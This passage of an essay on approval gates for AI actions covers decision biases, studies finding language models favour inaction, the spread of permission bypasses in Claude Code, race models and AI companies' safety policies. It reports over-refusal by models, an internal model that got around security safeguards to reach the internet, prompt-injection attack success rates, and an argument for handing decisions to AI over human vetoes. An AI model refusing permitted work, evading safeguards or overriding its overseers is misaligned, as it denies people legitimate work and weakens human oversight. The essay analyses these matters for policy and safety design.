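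Bostrom and Ord also describe a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred their own service, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one. Some customers may have had good reasons to prefer what they had, since a household used to power cuts may already own a generator. Such reasons are less likely to apply to the imaginary inheritance.

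Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. It is separate from status quo bias, the preference for keeping things as they are. *CogBias* (2026), a study of biases in language models, lists the two together but notes that earlier experiments had separated them. Under a default-deny gate, both biases favour refusal. Under an objection window, the AI's action goes ahead unless the approver objects, so status quo bias favours objecting while omission bias favours doing nothing.

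An experiment by the economist Steven Levitt provides better evidence that people stick with the status quo too often. He invited people who were undecided about matters from divorce to hair colour to let a virtual coin toss help them decide. They tossed about 20,000 coins, according to My Money Blog. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) found that, for important decisions, people whose coin came up in favour of a change were more likely to make it, more satisfied with their decision and happier six months later than people whose coin came up against it.

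The coin toss matters because it assigns advice at random, whereas people who choose to change may differ from those who don't. If these people had weighed their options well, the undecided ones should have ended up about equally happy whether or not they made the change. Levitt's rule of thumb, quoted in *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), is to choose the change whenever you cannot decide.

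That rule suits a gate on reversible actions better than one on irreversible actions. The volunteers were mostly deciding about their own lives, and someone who regrets leaving a job can look for another. Six months is also too short to reveal many slow harms, and an average gain in happiness is weak evidence about rare disasters. The experiment suggests that an undecided approver refuses too many ordinary changes, but it doesn't justify using a coin toss to decide on an irreversible one, such as signing a permanent treaty.

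### AI approvers

Replacing a person with an AI system may make these biases worse. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared four language models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct) with 285 people from a representative US sample. Each person and model faced 13 moral dilemmas, on topics such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did.

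The models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases persisted in the models when the researchers reworded the dilemmas for a second experiment with 474 people, and again when they used everyday conflicts from an online forum. If a gate asks a model "Do you approve?", both biases would favor blocking the action, because "no" is the answer that stops it.

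Chatbot training may cause both biases. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed them, but the version without chatbot training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments did not. Although this comparison covers only one family of models, it suggests that developers can introduce the biases while trying to make a chatbot behave well, and might be able to remove them.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested some newer models in October 2026 on two versions of each scenario. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer. In the first version, a friend is waiting for the driver's permission to end its suffering, and in the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that answers "no" both times, neither permitting nor objecting, lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so its answers follow the default rather than the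 outcome. Approvers face the first question under a default-deny gate and the second under an objection window.

The main test used 218 scenarios chosen because five simulated moral philosophers disagreed about them. Choosing scenarios this way makes the bias look more common than it is, so the last column gives results for scenarios drawn at random from the full set of 657.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Inaction in both, random scenarios |
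|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 5.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 9.6% |

A model that tossed a coin would choose inaction in both versions a quarter of the time and action in both equally often, so the gap between the first two columns is more informative than either column alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned strongly towards inaction, while Grok 4.3 was inconsistent in both directions. Lee and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show whether newer models are still more biased than humans. Inaction was always the "no" answer, so the test can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Choosing inaction in both versions may do little harm when the two outcomes are about equally good.

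Oh and Demberg (2025) give another reason not to rely on exact percentages. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, they found that models' moral answers could shift when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". A company should therefore test an AI approver with the same wording its gate will use.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in eight other models, which on average chose inaction in both versions 30% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step cut this to 14%, but they then chose action in both versions 14% of the time, up from 6%. Asking a model to give a tentative answer and then imagine the opposite default raised the average rate of inaction in both versions to 57%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model already leaning towards inaction uses the extra reasoning to defend it. Asking for a general moral principle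 before any answer lowered the rate from 30% to 21%.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status-quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, we can ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. Someone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. If they have no good explanation, we should suspect bias, because a quantity can take many values and few of them are best.

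Suppose an approver refuses to let an agent delete one of three copies of a company's records, and also refuses to pay for a fourth. These refusals are reasonable if the approver can show that the third copy prevents a realistic loss and a fourth would prevent almost none, but they are suspect if the only argument is that the company has always kept three.

For the permanent treaty, the quantity could be the share of humanity's future resources that binding agreements cover, which the treaty would raise to nearly all. Officials who refuse to sign would probably also refuse to cancel existing agreements, so they have to explain why the present share is best. Existing agreements are unlikely to be ideal for technology their drafters never imagined.

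The officials can answer that the test is less decisive for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, since the best point could easily lie between nothing and everything. A fairer test would compare small steps, such as a ten-year agreement covering slightly more resources and the repeal of an agreement covering slightly fewer. Officials who refused both would find that harder to defend. The officials can also object that the treaty is permanent, whereas later governments can extend a small agreement or replace a cancelled one. That is a good reason to reject a treaty with no exit clause, but it doesn't justify rejecting the same division of resources for ten years.

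Bostrom and Ord also discuss other answers, such as that switching to a better arrangement may be more trouble than it is worth, as it might be if the United States adopted metric units, or that the change may risk great harm for a small benefit. To deal with the difficulty of switching, they suggest a second test. They imagine a town where poison in the water makes everyone slightly less intelligent, and the town offsets the damage with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence. When the poison later disappears, nobody would add more of it to stop people becoming cleverer than before. They argue that if the higher intelligence is worth keeping, it was probably worth seeking in the first place.

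A loose equivalent for the treaty is to ask whether officials would repeal it if their predecessors had signed it 20 years ago and it had worked as its text describes. If they would keep it, they must object either to the transition or to the chance that the treaty won't work as described. The second objection is serious because they can't check the forecasts behind the treaty.

The reversal test shifts the burden of proof, so failing it doesn't show that the action is good. Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs modifying, that it applies in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked one way to meet the burden.

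### When both choices are risky

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strong precautionary principle defeats itself. Such a principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. But doing nothing may also cause serious harm, so a regulator who applied the principle to every risk would have to forbid both action and inaction. Hiring more reviewers would not resolve this paralysis, though it does help when an approval gate has too many requests.

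Suppose an agent proposes an urgent security patch for a hospital. The patch has a 1% chance of permanently destroying patient records, and leaving the system unpatched has a 5% chance of letting attackers destroy them. A rule against every option that risks irreversible loss forbids both patching and not patching. A default-deny gate avoids this deadlock only because it checks the risk of acting and not the risk of waiting. It holds the patch because of the 1% risk, which leaves the hospital with the 5% risk until someone approves the patch.

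People often avoid the problem by noticing only some of the risks. Sunstein does not reject all precaution, and has defended special care about irreversible and catastrophic harm, but that care has to cover the harm from waiting too. Bostrom and Ord similarly argue that uncertainty about unforeseen effects favours the status quo only if the expected harm from bad surprises is greater than the expected benefit from good ones, and that a full account of a change's risks includes the dangers it would remove.

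### Agreements that cannot wait

A refusal can be irreversible when an offer depends on the parties not knowing how things will turn out. A homeowner who turns down fire insurance, for example, cannot buy cover for a fire after it has happened. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to agreements between rival countries before advanced AI transforms the world.

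Suppose two powers each have an even chance of gaining total dominance. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, meaning that each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable. If *p* is a power's chance of winning, its expected utility without a deal is

*p* log₁₀(10,000) + (1 − *p*) log₁₀(1) = 4*p*

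A guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units would be just as good. At even odds that is 100 units, so each power would get 50 times as much from the deal as it needs to be willing to sign. The total gain from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after both sides receive the least they would accept:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Gain from a deal |
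|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides will accept an even split only while the stronger side's chance of winning is below about 92%. If the officials refuse at even odds and later evidence raises one side's chance to 95%, that side will no longer accept its half, 5,000. Once one side has won, the two have nothing left to negotiate. Forethought shows that the expected gain from a deal shrinks over time whatever the starting odds, because news that makes the odds more uneven reduces the gain by more than news that makes them more even would increase it.

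This reverses the usual argument for waiting. Waiting may reveal whether the treaty has a hidden flaw, but it also tends to reveal who is winning, which destroys the deal. Officials should therefore hurry any checks on the treaty, so that they find any flaw before they learn who is winning.

The size of the gain depends heavily on how much the powers dislike risk. If each extra unit were worth the same as the last, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units and neither side would want the deal. If utility rose with the square root of resources, the gamble would be worth about 2,550. Under the logarithmic assumption, a power with a 50% chance of winning should sign despite a 45% chance that a flaw in the treaty will leave both sides with 1 unit. If the flaw could leave them with a ten-thousandth of a unit, far worse than losing, the highest acceptable chance falls to about 22%. Officials who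 can't rule out such a flaw can't treat signing as the cautious choice either.

Forethought also warns that a power that becomes confident it will win has a strong reason to break the deal, and no higher authority can stop it. The two sides could grow at the same pace so that neither gets far enough ahead to win outright, or they could rely on AI systems to enforce the terms, but nobody has tested enforcement by AI. Forethought's other warning is that people may make enormous commitments before they are wise enough to understand them. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

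Forethought suggests several safeguards, including expiry dates, renegotiation in stages, limits on how much anyone can commit, and ways to cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But by the time a deal expires, one side may be much stronger and demand better terms, and both may race to gain strength beforehand. Forethought favours allowing some early deals with safeguards, and considers power-sharing between major powers the most promising kind but also the hardest to achieve.

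### In defence of refusing

Defenders of default-deny can still reply that a company can usually approve a refused action later. The reply fails when the opportunity will disappear, as it may for the treaty. It is also weaker in practice, because a company may never return to a proposal it could still approve.

They can also say that the existing state has been tested and the new one hasn't. A database configuration that has run for three years has survived heavy traffic, hardware failures and user mistakes, and its replacement may fail in ways that nobody has imagined. But a good record is useful only while conditions stay similar. Bostrom and Ord give the example of a taste for sugar, which helped our ancestors when food was scarce but is harmful where sweets are plentiful. An international order that has avoided a world war for decades offers some reassurance about next year, but less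 about a year in which AI lets one country overpower the rest.

A third defence is that the approver's reluctance may offset the proposer's enthusiasm. People and AI systems tend to propose the actions they rate most highly, so they will often have overestimated the value of what they propose. If proposers overstate benefits by $40 on average and approvers undervalue every action by $40, the errors cancel out.

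The two biases will rarely match that well. An approver with a general dislike of change discounts a careful proposer's figures as much as a reckless one's. A company that has compared past forecasts with results can correct each proposer's figures directly, and then wants an unbiased approver. The biases can also add up. If an AI agent and an AI approver both lean towards inaction, the agent will fail to propose some good actions and the approver will refuse some of those it does propose.

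### Handing the decisions to AI

Some people think human approvers should eventually give up most of these decisions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could become more virtuous than people, much more intelligent, and fast enough for a rapidly changing world. These systems should also be willing to change their values after careful moral reasoning, because humanity's current values may contain serious errors. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over such a system to an amateur's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

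On this view, advice from AI would not be enough, because people would tend to veto the advice that mattered most. The most important moral corrections may be the ones people least want to hear, such as changes to how they treat animals or digital minds, and people often ignore moral conclusions that would require them to give something up.

The proposal has six conditions. People should have strong evidence that the AI systems have no hidden motive to deceive them. The systems should be good at moral philosophy, which professional philosophers could help judge. They must not fix their values permanently without very good reason. Their preferences should be stable and change only for good reasons. They should be far more intelligent than people before they take over most decisions. Finally, they should have made good decisions at lower stakes, such as running a company, and then have advised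 people on major decisions for a time.

Critics object that giving up control to AI is irreversible. Bentham's Bulldog replies that keeping people in charge can have irreversible results too, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. An early handoff should still be reversible if possible, through a legal process that lets people take back control. To prevent a company or government from using its own AI to seize power, the plan could require AI systems from several developers to agree.

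An uninformed veto adds little, as the chess comparison shows, but thousands of games with clear results have established how good Carlsen is. Nobody has a comparable record for permanent treaties, and success at running a company may not show how a system would handle an unprecedented situation. People also have to judge whether the six conditions hold, so deciding whether to hand over control raises the same problem as approving a proposal they don't understand.

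Lee and colleagues' results bear on the condition about stable preferences. On the selected dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed with the default in about 18% of pairs, and Grok 4.3's did in about 27%. The dilemmas were deliberately hard, but the decisions that Bentham's Bulldog wants to hand over are hard too.

### Treating both choices alike

A company can block irreversible AI actions until someone approves them and still make approvers examine refusal as closely as approval. It could have requesters state on the form what will happen if nobody acts, how likely that is, and when the opportunity will end. At the hospital, the approver would see the 5% risk beside the 1% risk. For the treaty, officials would see that the offer may disappear as one side gains an advantage.

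Written reasons for denials also help if they are specific. A proposer can act on "nobody has tested the backup since March" but not on "too risky." Approvals should require equally long reasons, or busy approvers will say yes to avoid the paperwork. Approvers should write down the main considerations before they decide, because people may defend their first answer, as the language models seemed to.

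A company can adapt the deer experiment to measure how much the default affects approvers' decisions. It tells one group of approvers that a database migration needs their permission, and another that the same migration will run at midnight unless they cancel it. If 40% of the first group would start it and 30% of the second would cancel it, the migration would go ahead 40% of the time under one default and 70% under the other, although its merits are identical. An AI approver can answer both versions, but in separate sessions so its first answer doesn't influence the second.

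Every denial should also have a reconsideration date that falls before the opportunity ends. In the earlier example of an agent that makes 1,000 proposals a year, the approver blocks 98 good actions and 18 harmful ones. If a second, independent review is as accurate as the first, it will release about 88 of the good actions and about 2 of the harmful ones. At $100 per good action and $5 per review, reconsidering all 116 denials pays only if each harmful action costs less than about $4,600. If harmful actions cost more than that, the company should reopen a denial only when someone has new evidence or has fixed the problem the approver identified.

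## How exemptions spread when competitors do not gate

Reopening denials can rescue good actions only if proposals reach the gate. Many don't, because people create exemptions that let actions skip the required approval. Users do this to save time, and companies do it partly because they fear that rivals without a gate will overtake them.

### Users who switched off the prompts

Claude Code originally asked permission by default before writing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes this default as deliberately conservative and acknowledges that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. They could write an allow-rule, which lets the agent run a certain kind of command without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands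 by June 2026, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules were broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can also delete a database. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are percentages of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had in effect removed the gate; if they are percentages of rule-writers, about a quarter of all users had.

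In 25% of interactive sessions, users had the prompts off from the start. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used this bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, but that figure includes people who did so only once, so the 25% is a better guide to how often the gate was missing.

Each exemption can look reasonable to the person who creates it. Someone who has approved the same harmless Python script 30 times saves a few minutes a day with a rule that allows Python. But the rule stays in place after the task ends, so permission given on Monday to redraw a chart still applies on Friday, when the agent is working near a production database. Developers may also feel pressure from colleagues, since someone who answers every prompt can look slow beside someone who answers none. Gusto, the payroll company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing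 its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

### Did Anthropic abandon the gate or replace it?

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026. It opened the mode to all Claude Code users on 10 July and made it the default for new sessions on three paid plans from 14 August. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would switch the following week. In about seven months, a classifier replaced a person as the normal approver on these plans.

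One reading is that users undermined the gate until its owner abandoned it. The person whose files are at risk no longer approves each action. The company that sells the agent now also supplies the approver, and it benefits when agents run longer without stopping. Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave its newer models working for hours. It also designed or commissioned most of the tests that favour the change.

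Auto mode can also be read as Anthropic replacing a failing gate with a better one. Most commands still need approval before they run, and the classifier caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. Auto mode also closes some of the old exemptions. It ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, although narrower rules still let commands skip the classifier. There are some actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

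For routine commands, the second reading fits the evidence better, because the old gate depended on attention that users had mostly stopped giving. But the replacement does not reach everyone, since Anthropic did not change defaults that users had pinned, and only some people who had chosen another default got a one-time invitation to switch.

The remaining exemptions matter more once the gate works well. Suppose harmful commands are spread evenly across sessions, a quarter of sessions still bypass every check, and the rest move from human approval to the classifier. The overall catch rate then rises from about 10% to about 67%, and three-quarters of the harmful commands that still get through come from the sessions without a gate. Improving the classifier would then help less than persuading people to use it. Anthropic's bypass figures date from before the change of default, so it is unclear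 from them whether a less annoying gate has brought those users back.

Vendors also have a commercial reason to keep a bypass. OpenAI's rival coding agent, Codex, offers a "Full Access" mode as well as automatic review, and a vendor that removed its bypass might lose impatient customers. The danger of a bypass depends on the model. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attempts succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.8% under automatic review. With Anthropic's latest models, 0.09% succeeded without a gate and none with one. The attacks were tuned against an older Claude model, so the comparison between companies is less informative than the comparison between modes. A user whose model nearly always resists such attacks will see little benefit from the gate, and may switch it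 off without considering the agent's own mistakes.

### A game between two firms

Competition can make an exemption attractive even to a company that would prefer everyone to have a gate. Suppose two firms sell services run by AI agents, and each decides whether to gate irreversible actions. A firm without a gate works faster and takes customers from one that has a gate. If neither has a gate, accidents drive customers away from both. The first number in each cell is the firm's profit and the second is its rival's:

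| | Rival gates | Rival does not gate |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm gates** | 8, 8 | 1, 9 |
| **Firm does not gate** | 9, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival gates, the firm earns 9 by dropping its own gate and 8 by keeping it. If the rival doesn't gate, the firm earns 2 by dropping its gate and 1 by keeping it. Dropping the gate is better in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice, so both drop their gates and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 8 each by keeping them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and firms can end up in it without being reckless or mistaken about the danger.

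Now suppose a firm without a gate must pay an expected 2 in liability. Dropping the gate then yields 7 instead of 9 if the rival gates, and 0 instead of 2 if it doesn't. Keeping the gate still yields 8 or 1, so it is the better choice in both cases. Any charge above 1 would be enough, because a firm never gains more than 1 by dropping its gate. The charge can therefore be much smaller than the 6 that each firm loses when both drop their gates.

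### The race to build powerful AI first

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a version of this problem in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins. Each team has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. The enmity *e* is how much each team would mind losing to the other.

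Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning in that way is worth about *s* − *d* to it, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will accept second place as long as

*s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or full safety if its lead is larger than the enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would reduce that chance to 20%.

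In the race model, a team that is far enough ahead can keep its gate without anyone's agreement. The two-firm game has no leader, so it leaves out this possibility. Surprisingly, teams in the race model can take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own, because they learn when the race is close. Adding more teams can also raise the danger. The race model leaves out liability, inspections and any chance to negotiate partway through, so its percentages illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts.

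### Harm to oneself and harm to everyone

The argument that a gate is pointless when rivals have none is much stronger for some harms than for others. If an agent deletes its own company's database, the company suffers the loss whatever its competitors do, so a gate that prevents the deletion is just as useful when rivals have none. Competition can make delays more harmful, because a slow company may lose customers, but it doesn't make the database less valuable. A company that drops such a gate only because others have may be copying their mistake.

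For shared harms, such as an AI-assisted attack that brings down a national power grid, a rival might cause the loss anyway. Let *u* be the chance that a company causes the disaster without a gate, *g* the chance with one, and *r* the chance that somebody else causes it. If these chances are independent, the gate reduces the total chance of disaster by

(*u* − *g*)(1 − *r*)

Suppose a gate cuts a company's own chance of causing a disaster from 10% to 1%. With no rivals, the gate removes 9 percentage points of risk. With one ungated rival that has a 10% chance of causing the disaster, it removes 8.1 points, and with nine such rivals, about 3.5. The gate loses nearly all its value only when somebody else is almost certain to cause the disaster, so "someone else will do it" is a weak excuse for not gating when each company's risk is small.

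The company may still decline to pay for the gate, even if the gate does some good, because it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone. That is a reason for a law or a charge.

In many cases, the harm falls both on the party that took the risk and on others. PocketOS lost its data, but the rental firms and their customers also had their Saturday disrupted. The permanent treaty is mostly a shared risk, because officials who refuse to sign it protect their own country only if other governments can't adopt it and impose its enforcement system on outsiders.

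### Exemptions in company safety policies

AI companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to train or release a model. Release can be irreversible, since nobody can take back a dangerous capability once others have copies of the model. Two leading companies have written rules for this decision that depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's own leaders decide whether a model passes this default-deny gate, with advice from an internal safety group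 and oversight from a board committee.

OpenAI's framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

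Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it appeared. The conditions rule out the worst outcome, in which companies undercut each other until none has any safeguards, but they let the least careful developer set the level that everyone else may approach. The condition about overall risk also has a gap. If five companies relax their rules in turn and each adds one percentage point of risk, every step may look too small to be meaningful while the total rises by five points.

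Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A complete rewrite in February 2026 dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The current version, 3.4 (2026), took effect on 8 July and separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix lists commitments that depend on competitors.

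The appendix applies its firmest commitments to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs. It will also try to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable, but won't necessarily delay to do so.

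| What is known about competitors | OpenAI | Anthropic, for highly capable models |
|---|---|---|
| They are far behind | Requirements stay in force | Promises to delay until it can argue that risk is contained |
| They all have strong safeguards | Requirements stay in force | Promises to delay until it matches them |
| One has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May relax requirements, on four conditions | No promise to delay if the race is close |
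| The evidence is unclear | Requirements stay in force | Relies on its own judgement |

The last row may matter most, because companies rarely know much about each other's unreleased models. When evidence is missing, the gate stays closed under OpenAI's text, while Anthropic's firmest promises stay inactive under its own. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

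Anthropic's first condition closely follows the race model, in which a team's lead limits how careful it can be. The second resembles an offer to gate if the rival does. If both firms in the two-firm game made that offer and could check each other, each would earn 8, and neither could do better by removing its gate. If neither can prove that it is careful, neither offer takes effect.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

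Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on all developers. It says that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

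A strict gate can increase total risk if it drives enough customers to a more dangerous rival. Suppose a careful company and a rival each do half of the industry's work. The industry's risk would be 20 if the rival did everything, 10 if the careful company did everything without a strict gate, and 1 if it did everything with one. Without the gate, the total is 15. With it, the total falls to 10.5 if the careful company keeps half the work, and rises above 15 only if its share drops below about 26%. If the rival were no more dangerous than the careful company without its gate, adding the gate could not increase the total, however many customers the company lost to the rival.

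The argument therefore holds only if the rivals are considerably worse and a gate would shift a large share of the work to them. The example leaves out the influence and research that a company loses by falling behind, which would strengthen Anthropic's case, and the possibility that the whole field slows down when one leading company stops, which would weaken it. A company has an obvious interest in believing that its rivals are more dangerous, so outsiders should want evidence for both conditions.

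Critics were mainly concerned about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. If the company best known for such promises can't keep one, others have less reason to make them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes an initial reaction that was "rather negative". But it stresses that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard and added new duties, including regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

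A promise to stop that lapses whenever stopping becomes expensive gives competitors little to rely on. But a promise that everyone expects a company to break under pressure isn't much more reliable, and the new text at least specifies when Anthropic might continue. It also states that Anthropic may pause even when the appendix doesn't require it to.

A company can create an exemption more quietly by changing the trigger. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic decided that AI greatly accelerating research would not cross its threshold for automated research if overall progress were no faster than before because other sources of progress had slowed. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may not lead to that. Still, fewer situations now activate the strictest commitments. Anthropic's board can approve such changes after consulting a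 trust that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic records them in a public changelog.

### Companies that paused anyway

Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down without waiting for the other to promise the same. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, until at least January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay is at least six weeks and could grow if the safety and security work isn't finished.

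Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a general rule of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic will accept alone is about a fifth as long as the one it wants for everyone. This may be partly because the shorter wait is an experiment, but the difference also gives a rough idea of how much competition can shorten a waiting period.

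These pauses show that a company that stops alone doesn't always lose as much as it would in the two-firm game. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after its announcement, but one morning's share price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been listed for less than two weeks and was the subject of rumours about a breakthrough in code-breaking. Six weeks is also a short delay. And because each company chose its own pause, it can resume whenever it likes, so a rival can't plan around the pause.

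Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also spread good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. In the two-firm game, a firm would do better to keep its gate, whatever its rival did, if the gate brought it more than 1 in better recruits or more loyal customers. Amodei concedes that this approach works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

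Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety. If the industry's best practice is still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, spreading it may not make up for the extra speed. Recruits might also exaggerate a practice's importance to fit in with their new employer. Amodei's evidence is his experience of hiring, which can show that rivals are interested but not that they accept burdensome limits.

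### Rules that bind every competitor

If a law requires every firm to gate irreversible AI actions, no firm can gain customers by dropping its gate. Amodei proposes US legislation with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier AI development. He wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. If federal law were a maximum, it would exempt companies from any stricter state gate.

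OpenAI has also argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, "not private companies acting alone", in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

The government's main response so far is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives from six companies signed in September. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the accord recommends internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. Several of the companies' existing practices already match these recommendations. An auditor could make a broken promise easier to detect, but the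 accord sets no penalty for breaking one, so it leaves the payoffs in the two-firm game almost unchanged.

A firmer agreement among companies may conflict with competition law. Lawfare discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. A company that pauses by itself raises little concern, because US law against collusion applies to agreements. The legal risk increases with how firmly the scheme commits its members, but firm commitments are also what make it useful. If a statute required the pause, the companies would not need to agree on it among themselves.

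National laws don't bind foreign rivals. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he also supports safety talks with China and export controls on AI chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. This is the same point about leads as in the race model, and it applies only while the United States keeps its lead.

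For ordinary agents, a shared supplier can sometimes hold competitors to the same rule, as a law would. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions covers every customer that uses its API, so no customer gains an advantage over another by refusing it. Customers can move to a host without a delay, but that takes much more effort than adding an allow-rule.

### Detecting cheats and making them pay

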